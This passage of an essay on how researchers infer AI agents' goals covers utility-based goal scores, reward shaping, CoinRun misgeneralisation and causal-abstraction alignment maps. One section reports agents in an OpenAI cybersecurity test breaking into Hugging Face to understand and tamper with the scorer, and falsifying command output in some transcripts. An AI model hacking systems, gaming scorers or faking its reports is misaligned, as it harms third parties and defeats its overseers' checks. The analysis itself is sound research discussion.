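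The second definition is for an unknown utility function. It uses the highest score that any utility function in some class achieves. The class may contain every function of certain *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If that is the only target variable, there are effectively three functions to try, in which the mouse likes getting the cheese, dislikes it, or doesn't care.

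MacDermott and colleagues tried both definitions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. When they replaced 10% of an optimal agent's moves with random ones, its score for this reward was 2.4. With 70% or more random moves, the score was almost 0. The score for an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 at 10% random moves to 0.09 at 90%.

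They then kept the agent optimal and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three. They explain that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to. The score rose again to 18.9 with four squares, which doesn't fit this explanation. The score for an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did, and therefore scored higher. To find out whether the agent would go to the other goal squares, somebody would have to block the nearest ones.

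The search for the best utility function can also miss it. With one goal square, the function it found scored only 34.3, although the true reward scores 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm gives only a lower bound when it searches with a neural network, as it did here.

The choice of target variables matters even more. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. If researchers leave out the variable that a system pursues, its score will be misleadingly low. The score also depends on which situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may reach different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

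MEG can't always distinguish means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if the mouse can get the cheese only by reaching a certain square, it will score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese.

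### Comparing a policy with random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a score that doesn't require a candidate goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a nearly optimal policy for it. The score is

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}.$$

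Suppose there are 16 possible policies, and a quarter of all reward functions lead to π. Then *G* is (1/4)/(1/16) = 4. In larger environments there are too many cases to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess whether a policy came from a random reward function or was itself picked at random. If both kinds are equally common in the training examples and the classifier gives probability *p* to the random reward function, *G* is *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *p* should be 0.8, which again gives 4. They also use *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few states, because these should produce policies that look further ahead.

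Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put, since policies that maximise a reward tended to keep moving and to keep more states within reach. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on maths problems. One version learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and another from a single random token. A classifier using the models' internal activations could distinguish the two versions, even on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse training detectably changes a network's activations, but it doesn't show that the network becomes more goal-directed.

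A high ratio would suggest that a system is pursuing a goal, but not which one. A mouse that always finds the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it would get the same ratio if rewards for and against cheese were equally likely. MEG at least returns the utility function that best fits the system's behaviour.

### Differences between goals that don't affect behaviour

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the agent's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this ambiguity unproblematic because the order of the agent's preferences stays the same. *Representation theorems*, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, construct the utility function from the agent's preferences between gambles, so it represents nothing beyond those preferences. Suppose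 an agent is indifferent between a gem for certain and a 70% chance of a coin, with nothing otherwise. Then the gem's value lies 70% of the way from the value of nothing to the value of the coin. We can write the three values as 0, 0.7 and 1, or as 20, 34 and 40, because the zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature.

Representation theorems don't show that the agent has learned anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that it may be possible to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that moves entirely at random. They add that Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives beliefs as well as utilities, requires a ranking of all the agent's possible actions, whereas the agent's policy reveals only the top-ranked one.

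When rewards arrive step by step, a less obvious change also leaves the best policy the same. Let γ be the discount, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its value, and let Φ give any number we like to each state. Engineers who want to speed up training sometimes use *potential-based reward shaping*, which replaces the reward *R* for going from state *s* to state *s′* with

$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

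The extra terms cancel along any path, because the agent gains γΦ(*s′*) on entering a state *s′* and loses Φ(*s′*), discounted by one more step, on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and this is the same whatever the agent does.

For example, take two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4. The agent originally earns 1 for every step that ends in B.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
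|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 |

With the original reward, staying in B for good is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and stepping out and coming straight back is worth 1. With the shaped reward, these values are −2 and −3. Either way, the agent should go to B and stay there. But the original reward describes an agent that likes being in B, while the shaped one describes an agent that likes arriving in B, dislikes being there, and stays only because leaving is worse.

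No observation of this agent's choices could show which of the two descriptions is correct. Making its moves less reliable wouldn't help, because the extra terms cancel however likely each step is. Changing the agent's discount factor, γ, would help. Suppose someone raises γ to 0.9 and leaves the rewards in the table unchanged. With the original reward, the agent still stays in B. With the shaped reward, staying in B for good now gives a total of −10, whereas leaving gives −4 once and staying in A gives 0, so the agent leaves B and doesn't return. If a network stores its reward and its discount in separate states, a definition by causal role can distinguish the two goals by the effect of altering the discount.

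### Rational, perverse or indifferent

If the agent chooses well, rescaling and shaping are the only obstacles to inferring its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we can infer if the agent might choose badly. They divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy, so further observation would add nothing.

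Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. An agent that always goes to the coin could be a rational planner with a reward of +1 for the coin, or a perverse planner, which always does what its reward function ranks worst, with a reward of −1 for the coin. Its planner could also ignore rewards and send it to the coin regardless, in which case its reward could be 0 everywhere. This is a problem for anyone trying to help a person by working out what they value, because for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function makes the helper's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

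Armstrong and Mindermann find that complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, does not rule out the strange pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the perverse description is about as simple as the rational one. The indifferent planner needs little more than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person has to be longer, because it must specify each bias exactly. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for various goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

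Armstrong and Mindermann concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that in some contrived languages the realistic account is the shortest. They doubt that this is true of any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. Another reply is that many biases may be the best use of a limited brain in the environment where humans evolved, so we could treat people as rational. They answer that this would be extremely difficult to do, and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution optimised for, which they don't.

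Their own solution is to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational or as a likely reward. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but they think people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. MEG has such an assumption built in, because it is limited to agents that pursue their goals with a certain kind of random error. It still doesn't determine the sign of the utility function, so avoiding the cheese scores as high as finding it.

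A definition by causal role settles the sign of a goal, because it identifies a target by where it sends the agent. Calling the coin planner's target state a hatred of coins, and the rest of the machine perverse, describes the same causes and effects in misleading words. Identifying targets this way is also a normative assumption, but the definition makes it explicit.

The indifferent planner also seems less of a problem when we consider how the system works internally. If the policy is complicated, the shortest program for it may well work by running a sensible planner on a reward function. Calling the two together the "planner" and setting the official reward to 0 doesn't remove the part that plays the role of a goal.

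Goals are still hard to infer from behaviour when an agent is partly irrational. An agent that goes to the coin 90% of the time may have the coin as its only goal and sometimes make mistakes, or it may have a different goal the other 10% of the time. Its moves could be identical in both cases, so researchers would have to check whether its target state changes when it doesn't go to the coin, or whether something interferes after it has chosen the coin.

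### Why new situations help

Changing the situation resolves other ambiguities. The CoinRun experiments of 2021 and 2022 are the standard example. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent's behaviour ruled out the coin as its main goal. This didn't establish that its goal was going right, because the coin had always been next to a wall in training, and the agent might have been heading for tall walls that faced left. Further experiments supported going right as the goal, but the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may still have attracted it slightly.

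They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. During training, seeking yellow and seeking a diagonal line had required the same moves, so only the new choice could show which feature had more influence on where the agent went.

In another maze, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. Language-model agents can behave similarly. Arghal and colleagues found one that picked up a key when there was no door to unlock. But a language model learned about keys from a vast amount of human text, so it is much harder to say which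 situations are new to it. The outcome such an agent pursues also changes with its instructions, so, as MacDermott and colleagues note, one can see how goal-directed it is only by including the instruction among the target variables.

A new situation is informative only if the rival goals lead to different actions in it, so researchers have to think of those goals first. Langosco and colleagues could test whether walls mattered because they had noticed them. Behaviour also shows only the goal that guides the actions. In CoinRun, the agent's actor had learned a direction, while its critic had learned to value a location. Moving the coin could reveal the direction, but researchers had to examine the critic separately to learn that it valued a location.

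### What competent behaviour shows about beliefs

Behaviour can reveal more about an agent's beliefs if we already know its goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning is working out a policy from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning is working out the goal from a policy and a model. Their theorem, a follow-up to the one about causal models, concerns the third problem, which is working out the model from a policy and a known goal.

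They consider an agent that can pursue any goal it is given, including long sequences of subgoals. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, in the sense that it achieves each goal of depth up to *n* at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. If an action leads from one state to another with probability *P*, the agent's choices determine an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

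$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For *P* = 0.5 and a depth of 51, the estimate is within 0.1 if the agent always matches the best possible agent, and within 0.2 even if δ is 0.75.

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a certain door succeeds with probability 0.75, and an experimenter wants to know whether the robot has learned this. The experimenter gives it the goal of either pressing the left button and then having the door open on at most *k* of the next 100 attempts, or pressing the right button and then having it open on more than *k*. The button it presses first shows which result it treats as more likely. An ideal robot presses right when *k* is 74 and left when *k* is 75, so the experimenter can infer the probability from where it switches, without the robot having to say anything about doors.

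In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some of their goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about this case. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the next step, nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly.

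*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. For random choices, δ has to be below one half. If the robot tossed a coin to decide which button to press and then did its best, it would succeed exactly half the time, whatever the true probability. That is at least half the success rate of the best possible robot, so a robot with a failure rate of one half may know nothing about the door.

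As with the theorem about causal models, the experimenter has to supply the goals, and the result doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. If the robot switches at 70, it may think the door works 70% of the time, or it may like pressing the left button. Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's own model, which may be mistaken, if they assume that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it.

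### METR's account of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in shows how hard it is to infer a motive from behaviour alone. OpenAI at first said that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, after an investigation with Redwood Research, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' answers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the same change of mind by its author, who had assumed that the agents wanted the answer keys.

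The main evidence is what the agents wrote. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They include the agents' *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working out what to do. The investigators found that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other stated reasons were to get solutions to particular tasks, or to get shared infrastructure and login details.

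The circumstances also support METR's conclusion. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to get the answers without solving the tasks, so they had little need for an answer key. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so an agent that wanted a passing mark had good reason to find out how the scorer worked. This is better evidence than the break-in itself, which fits both motives. Its main weakness is that a reason in the chain of thought may not be what caused the action. Agents had also deliberately falsified the apparent output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were tests that were easy to notice.

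METR's wording is a reasonable summary of this evidence. To show that the agents had the goal as defined by its causal role, one would need to know what they would have done under different conditions. One test would be to rerun the agents from the point where they joined and tell them, truthfully, that the scorer doesn't check how they got their answers. If they wanted a passing mark, most should submit their answers and stop. If they wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake, they should carry on. The result would be clear only if the message changed what the agents believed without also changing what they wanted, for example by making them more cautious. Another test would be to delete the stated reason from an agent's chain of thought and see whether the agent still joins.

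Even these tests would not identify the realizer, the state that fills the goal's causal role. Butterfield and Gomes require a second description of that state to identify it, one that is independent of its role. For these agents, that description would specify a pattern of weights or activations, and METR's evidence doesn't include such a description.

The investigators would also have to say whose goal it was. About 700 agents took part, most of them running on one unreleased model, and they gave different reasons. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. If that agent ran on the same model as the others, the difference came from what each had read and written. The model's weights might then contain only a general tendency to seek a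 passing mark, while the interest in the scorer arose during the run. A company trying to prevent a repeat would need to know this, because correcting the agents' mistake about the scorer would remove their interest in it but not the general tendency.

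## Whether every system satisfies the definition

Researchers who look inside a network for the state that plays a goal's role may find nothing. But if the definition puts too few limits on what counts as a state, they will find such a state in every system they examine. A *triviality result* is a proof that nearly every system meets a definition, so we learn nothing about a system by showing that it meets the definition. One such result, about structural descriptions, dates from 1928, and there is now one about neural networks.

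### Newman's objection

In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell held that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science: we know that its parts stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not which relations these are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all. In logic, a relation can be any set of ordered pairs. Suppose someone claims that there are three different people and a relation that the first bears to the second, the second to the third, and nobody to themselves. The set containing only the pairs (Plum, Peacock) and (Peacock, Mustard) is such a relation. It exists whatever these people have done, so we learn from the claim only that there are at least three people.

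The same goes for a Ramsey sentence if its variables can stand for any relations and its O-terms describe only what we observe. As long as the theory has no false observational consequences and the world contains enough things, we can pick out sets of pairs that make the sentence true. We would then learn from the corridor theory how the agent moves in each layout, but almost nothing about what is inside the agent.

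In reply, Lewis insists that "causes" has its ordinary meaning, and a set of pairs can't cause a motor to turn. Another reply is to let the variables stand only for *natural* properties, which things share because they really are alike, and not for arbitrary collections. Lewis argued for a distinction of this kind in the 1980s.

Keeping "causes" fixed isn't enough on its own, as the reflex in the corridor shows. Its camera registers which side the coin is on but has no influence on the motor. Suppose a memory cell drives the motor, so that any positive voltage takes the machine right and any negative voltage takes it left. The cell normally holds +1. Let the map state be the camera reading, and define a "target state" as follows:

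- It has the value "end" when the cell holds +1.
- It has the value "coin" when the camera reads "left" and the cell holds −1, or when the camera reads "right" and the cell holds +2.

Setting this state to "coin" sends the machine to whichever side the camera shows, and setting it to "end" sends the machine right. The Ramsey sentence of the corridor theory is therefore true of the reflex, so by the definition the reflex has the same goal as the end planner. The word "causes" keeps its meaning here, because changing the voltage does change the machine's direction. But to set the state to "coin", an experimenter has to check the camera and choose the voltage to match, so the experimenter is the one steering the machine to the coin.

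Lewis's requirement that exactly one state fill the role doesn't help. One could invent many states that fill it for the reflex, and many more for the coin planner alongside its real target state. If they all count, the strict rule about ties implies that neither system has a goal. Restricting the definition to natural properties would exclude the invented states, but it would then need a criterion for which states of a machine are natural.

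### Rocks, walls and separate parts

Philosophers of computation had already faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every machine table of a simple kind. For example, a machine might pass through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second, *r*₁ to *r*₄. If "A" means "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and "B" means "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock also passes through A, B, A, B. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

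*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that these arguments treat the computer's state as a single whole and require very little of the mapping from object to computer. The rock matches only one run of the machine, not what the machine would have done with other inputs, which is what most of a machine table describes.

David Chalmers answered by describing a computation as a state with several components. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never occur. A rock's parts aren't arranged this way. The reflex's invented target state also fails the requirement for separate parts, because it overlaps with the camera, which is already the map state.

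This requirement also excludes states that researchers want to keep. If a network's two units hold *b* + *g* and *b* − *g*, the target *g* is perfectly separable, but neither unit holds *g* alone. Geiger and colleagues call it a key lesson of 1980s neural network research that training tends to produce shared, overlapping codes. Researchers therefore have to re-describe the activations before they look for separate parts. In this example, they would take half the sum and half the difference of the two units, which gives *b* and *g*. It is difficult to allow this kind of re-description without also allowing the kind that gave the reflex a goal.

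### Causal abstraction and its score

Geiger and colleagues base their account on *causal abstraction*, the relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed system. Their main example is a psychology task in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for two different shapes and two different faces, because both pairs differ, and no if the faces are identical. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it.

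A simple circuit solves the task. It has four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1. The variable *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the same and 0 otherwise, and *B*₂ is defined likewise for *A*₃ and *A*₄. The output *C* is 1 if *B*₁ equals *B*₂.

Geiger and colleagues also hand-build a small neural network that implements this circuit. Two of its units hold max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), which are equal only when the first two inputs are equal. Whether these units are equal therefore plays the role of *B*₁, and another two units do the same for *B*₂. In this network, each variable in the circuit has its own group of units.

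Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Researchers led by Geiger had earlier found no such grouping in a network trained on the task, but they found the circuit's variables by rotating the space of activations in a layer. A rotation gives every pattern of activations new coordinates, as taking sums and differences does. A function that assigns new coordinates in this way is called an *alignment map*. It has to be reversible so that researchers can change a coordinate and translate the result back into activations.

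They then test the match with an *interchange intervention*:

1. They run the network on a *source* input in which the first pair differs, translate the activations of one layer, and keep the coordinates assigned to *B*₁.
2. They run it on a *base* input in which both pairs match, replace the coordinates for *B*₁ with those from the source, translate back, and let the network finish.
3. They do the same to the circuit. The base input gives *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 1 and *C* = 1. Replacing *B*₁ with 0 changes *C* to 0, so the network should now answer no.

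*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network gives the circuit's answer. Researchers usually find the map by training it to make the network's answers match the circuit's on some pairs of inputs, then measure the accuracy on other pairs.

A high score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues describe a second machine for the same task, with two intermediate cells. *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, and *D*₂ holds the final answer, which the machine works out in one step from all four inputs. The machine outputs *D*₂ and never uses *D*₁. But someone can still translate its cells into the circuit's variables by setting *B*₁ to *D*₁, and *B*₂ to 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This translation gives the right value of *B*₂ on every input.

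Suppose both pairs match, so that *D*₁ and *D*₂ are both 1, and hence *B*₁ and *B*₂ are too. An experimenter changes *B*₁ to 0 and keeps *B*₂ at 1. Translating back sets *D*₁ to 0, and also *D*₂, because the two have to be equal. The machine's output is then "no", as the circuit predicts. Every interchange gives the predicted output, so the accuracy is 100%. Changing *D*₁ alone has no effect on the output. The predictions hold because translating back also overwrites the answer, just as the experimenter did the steering for the reflex.

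A linear map, such as a rotation, couldn't produce this result. Suppose the machine answers yes whenever *D*₂ is above ½. With a linear map, the value of *D*₂ after an interchange is a sum of one amount from the source and another from the base. Write *p*₁ or *p*₀ for the amount from a source in which *B*₁ is 1 or 0, and *q*₁ or *q*₀ for the amount from a base in which *B*₂ is 1 or 0. To agree with the circuit, these amounts must satisfy

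$$p_1+q_1>\tfrac12,\quad p_0+q_0>\tfrac12,\quad p_1+q_0\le\tfrac12,\quad p_0+q_1\le\tfrac12.$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four amounts total more than 1, but adding the last two shows that they total at most 1, so no linear map can pass every test. This argument depends on the machine reading its answer directly from *D*₂, so it doesn't apply to an early layer of a deep network, where much of the processing is still to come.

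### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect match is nearly always available if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They make five assumptions about the network and the algorithm, which is a causal model like the circuit:

1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
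2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable in the algorithm can have its own neuron, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm to every input.

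Therefore, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention, including interventions on several variables at once, has the effect the algorithm predicts.

The proof relies on there being far more patterns of activations than inputs. Activations are real numbers, so only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns ever occur. Sutter and colleagues give each pattern that does occur new coordinates, so that any one coordinate identifies the whole pattern. By assumption 2, the pattern identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm, so any coordinate can serve as *B*₁. An interchange mixes coordinates from different inputs, usually giving a combination that no input produces. The algorithm determines what the answer should be for this combination. By assumption 3, some pattern of activations leads to that answer. Infinitely many others do too,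 because a small enough change in the activations doesn't alter the answer. The map translates the combination into one of these patterns that is not yet in use.

The map is effectively an enormous lookup table with the algorithm written into it. The network contributes only correct answers to ordinary inputs and a supply of patterns that lead to each answer.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy assumption 2 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. Assumption 3 can fail because a language model may have words it can never output, but this seems to be rare.

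### How close this is to Newman

Sutter and colleagues also note that an algorithm can be an abstraction of a network only if the two give the same answers to ordinary inputs. So for any network that meets the first four assumptions, some alignment map exists exactly when the network gives the right answers. The claim that a map exists, which seemed to be about mechanism, therefore reduces to a claim about behaviour and a condition on size, just as Newman found that Russell's claim about structure reduced to one about numbers. A network that compares the pairs and one that has memorised every case would both implement the circuit. Each would also implement any rival algorithm for the same task, provided that the algorithm fits.

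Because the answers have to match, the theorem never assigns a coin planner the goal of an end planner. But it doesn't distinguish between systems that behave alike, such as the end planner and the reflex, and these cases were the main reason for looking inside the systems.

The parallel with Newman is incomplete, though, because his objection is a matter of logic, whereas the theorem depends on facts about the network. Suppose a trained end planner drops all information about the coin after its first layer. No function of the later layers, however complicated, could then recover the coin's location, so it would be wrong to claim that those layers contain a map state.

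Insisting that "causes" keep its ordinary meaning does not answer the theorem either, because when researchers use the map to change the activations, the network does then produce the predicted answer. The choice of states is arbitrary, as it was with the reflex. Excluding the unwanted matches requires restricting which states count, so the reply about natural properties is the one that matters for neural networks.

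Finally, the theorem covers only values that some input produces. If training has fixed a coin planner's target, no input sets the target to "end", so no interchange can either. The definition's clauses about what the planner would do with another target are therefore outside the theorem, although contrived states can satisfy them too. But a language agent often gets its target from a prompt, so inputs can change it. Suppose an agent goes to the coin when told to get the coin and goes right when told to go right. If it meets the other assumptions, some mapping gives it separate map and target states, even if it has only four unconnected habits, one for each combination of instruction and layout.

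### Experiments with trained and untrained networks

A map may exist but be too complicated for anyone to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. They compared three kinds. The first leaves the activations unchanged and selects individual neurons, the second is linear (rotations and reflections), and the third is a reversible neural network, whose complexity depends on its width and number of layers.

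The first experiment used the same/different task, with four numbers describing each object, and a network with three layers of 16 units that was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the score for the circuit fell substantially in the third layer. This is consistent with the network working out *B*₁ and *B*₂ early on and then combining them. The third layer is the last before the output, so it may hold little more than the answer, and the argument about sums would then explain the drop. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they gave no reason to think that the variables were in one layer and not another.

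The most complex map scored over 80% in the first layer of an untrained network with random weights.

The second task used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses this variable to pick the name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task.

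| Network | Can it do the task? | Accuracy with a complex map |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | yes | nearly perfect for the circuit |
| Small network, random weights | no | over 80% |
| Pythia, all four sizes, random weights | no | perfect or nearly so |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | no | lower than with random weights |
| Pythia 410M, trained | yes | nearly perfect |

The theorem doesn't account for the networks that can't do the task, since they violate assumption 5. They can still score well because an interchange replaces part of the translated activations, and translating back can then produce a pattern that leads to the right name. Without a replacement, translating there and back changes nothing, and the network makes its usual mistakes. These networks therefore don't implement the algorithm even on the loosest definition, which requires the right answers on ordinary runs.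 Because a score near 100% doesn't establish causal abstraction, anyone who reports one should also report the network's accuracy without interchanges.

Oddly, training made the small Pythia models harder to match. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes it hard to extract the necessary information with a map.

How complex a map had to be to score well was more informative than the best score. The 410M model began to learn the skill around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own performance.

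Sutter and colleagues found no accurate map for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then works out the answer from that copy and the other three objects in one step. Accuracy stayed around 50%, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. They think their reversible networks were too small, since further tests suggest that the activations still identify the first object. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding maps as a sign of how complex and contrived they must be. That is a fair reading of this failure, but it doesn't fit the other algorithms, for which Sutter and colleagues found maps without much trouble. It is also possible that no perfect map exists in this case. The objects consist of real numbers, which can't be listed one by one, so assumption 1 holds only because computers round them. The 50% accuracy is consistent both with limited capacity,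 in which case a larger map would eventually succeed, and with the theorem not applying, in which case no map would.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and say that, with unrestricted maps, practically every network implements every algorithm for its task. Researchers can still use such a map to control the network, making it do whatever the algorithm would do under a given intervention. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to Richens and Everitt's result that a competent agent's choices determine a causal model. In both cases, good performance guarantees some internal structure but doesn't restrict the map needed to find it.

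They deny that implementation in this sense explains much. They argue that it would be about all we could ask for if we cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs for one machine at one time. But we usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and want to know what it will do elsewhere and perhaps how it will change with further training. And a task such as "judge whether two things are the same" has no complete list of cases.

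In their example, a child succeeds at the same/different task with shapes and faces. If the child is using the circuit and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, the state we took for *B*₂ represented at most "same face". They also cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that these helped predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira.

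An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They trained a map on texts with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on texts with entirely different names, apparently because it had learned something about particular names. But their maps did work on new inputs of the same kind as the training data, so a test on held-out examples is too weak if the examples closely resemble that data. Sutter and colleagues say it would be interesting to find out why the maps worked on these inputs.

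The reply is convincing about explanation, but it leaves "implements" with very little content. If a realization claim about a goal required only implementation in this sense, it would again be a claim about behaviour. It seems better to make prediction part of the definition, so that a state counts as a goal only if the map that identifies it also predicts the effects of interventions in situations that weren't used to find the map. The definition can also name a range of situations, such as all mazes up to a certain size, from which the tests are a sample, so that whether a network has a goal doesn't depend on which tests someone happened to run.

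Prediction also helps with imperfect matches. Suppose a network follows the circuit except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A second circuit with this exception built in would fit perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network implements the second circuit, so it isn't making a mistake. Geiger and colleagues think the original circuit may still explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the network's answer for that pair as an error and tends to correct it. They add that we can't speak of a state misrepresenting anything unless we sometimes prefer the less accurate match.

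An agent might reach the coin in all but one of a hundred mazes. The goal "the coin, except in that maze" fits its record perfectly, but "the coin", despite one error, is more likely to predict its behavior correctly in the next hundred mazes. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) makes a related point about language. Someone who accepts only a circuit that implements a function clearly and exactly won't find one in a large network or in a brain.

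### Fixing the allowed maps in advance

Suppose a laboratory claims that some alignment map reveals a coin target in its agent. A rival team trains a map and gets a score of 50%. The laboratory can reply that the map was too small, as Sutter and colleagues said about their own failure, and it may well be right. No failed search can refute the claim, because there is always a larger map to try. A successful search doesn't support the claim much, since complex maps also succeed on networks with random weights.

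The claim becomes testable if the laboratory specifies in advance what it will allow. It could predict that a rotation of one particular layer will reveal the target in at most eight coordinates, and that interchanges will have the predicted effect in at least 90% of tests in mazes of a new shape. A score of 50% would then count against the claim. The search might still have missed the best rotation, but the rival team can repeat it from different starting points and check that their method finds the target in a network built to contain one. It would also be sensible to run the same search on the agent before training and report the difference. These tests address a narrower claim than the original, because even if the search fails, the agent may have a target that rotations can't isolate.

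Researchers met much the same problem with *probes*, small programs trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled how complex a probe should be, despite several proposals, such as testing how much a probe can memorise or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. Causal abstraction became popular partly because researchers hoped it would overcome the limits of probes, but alignment maps have the same problem.

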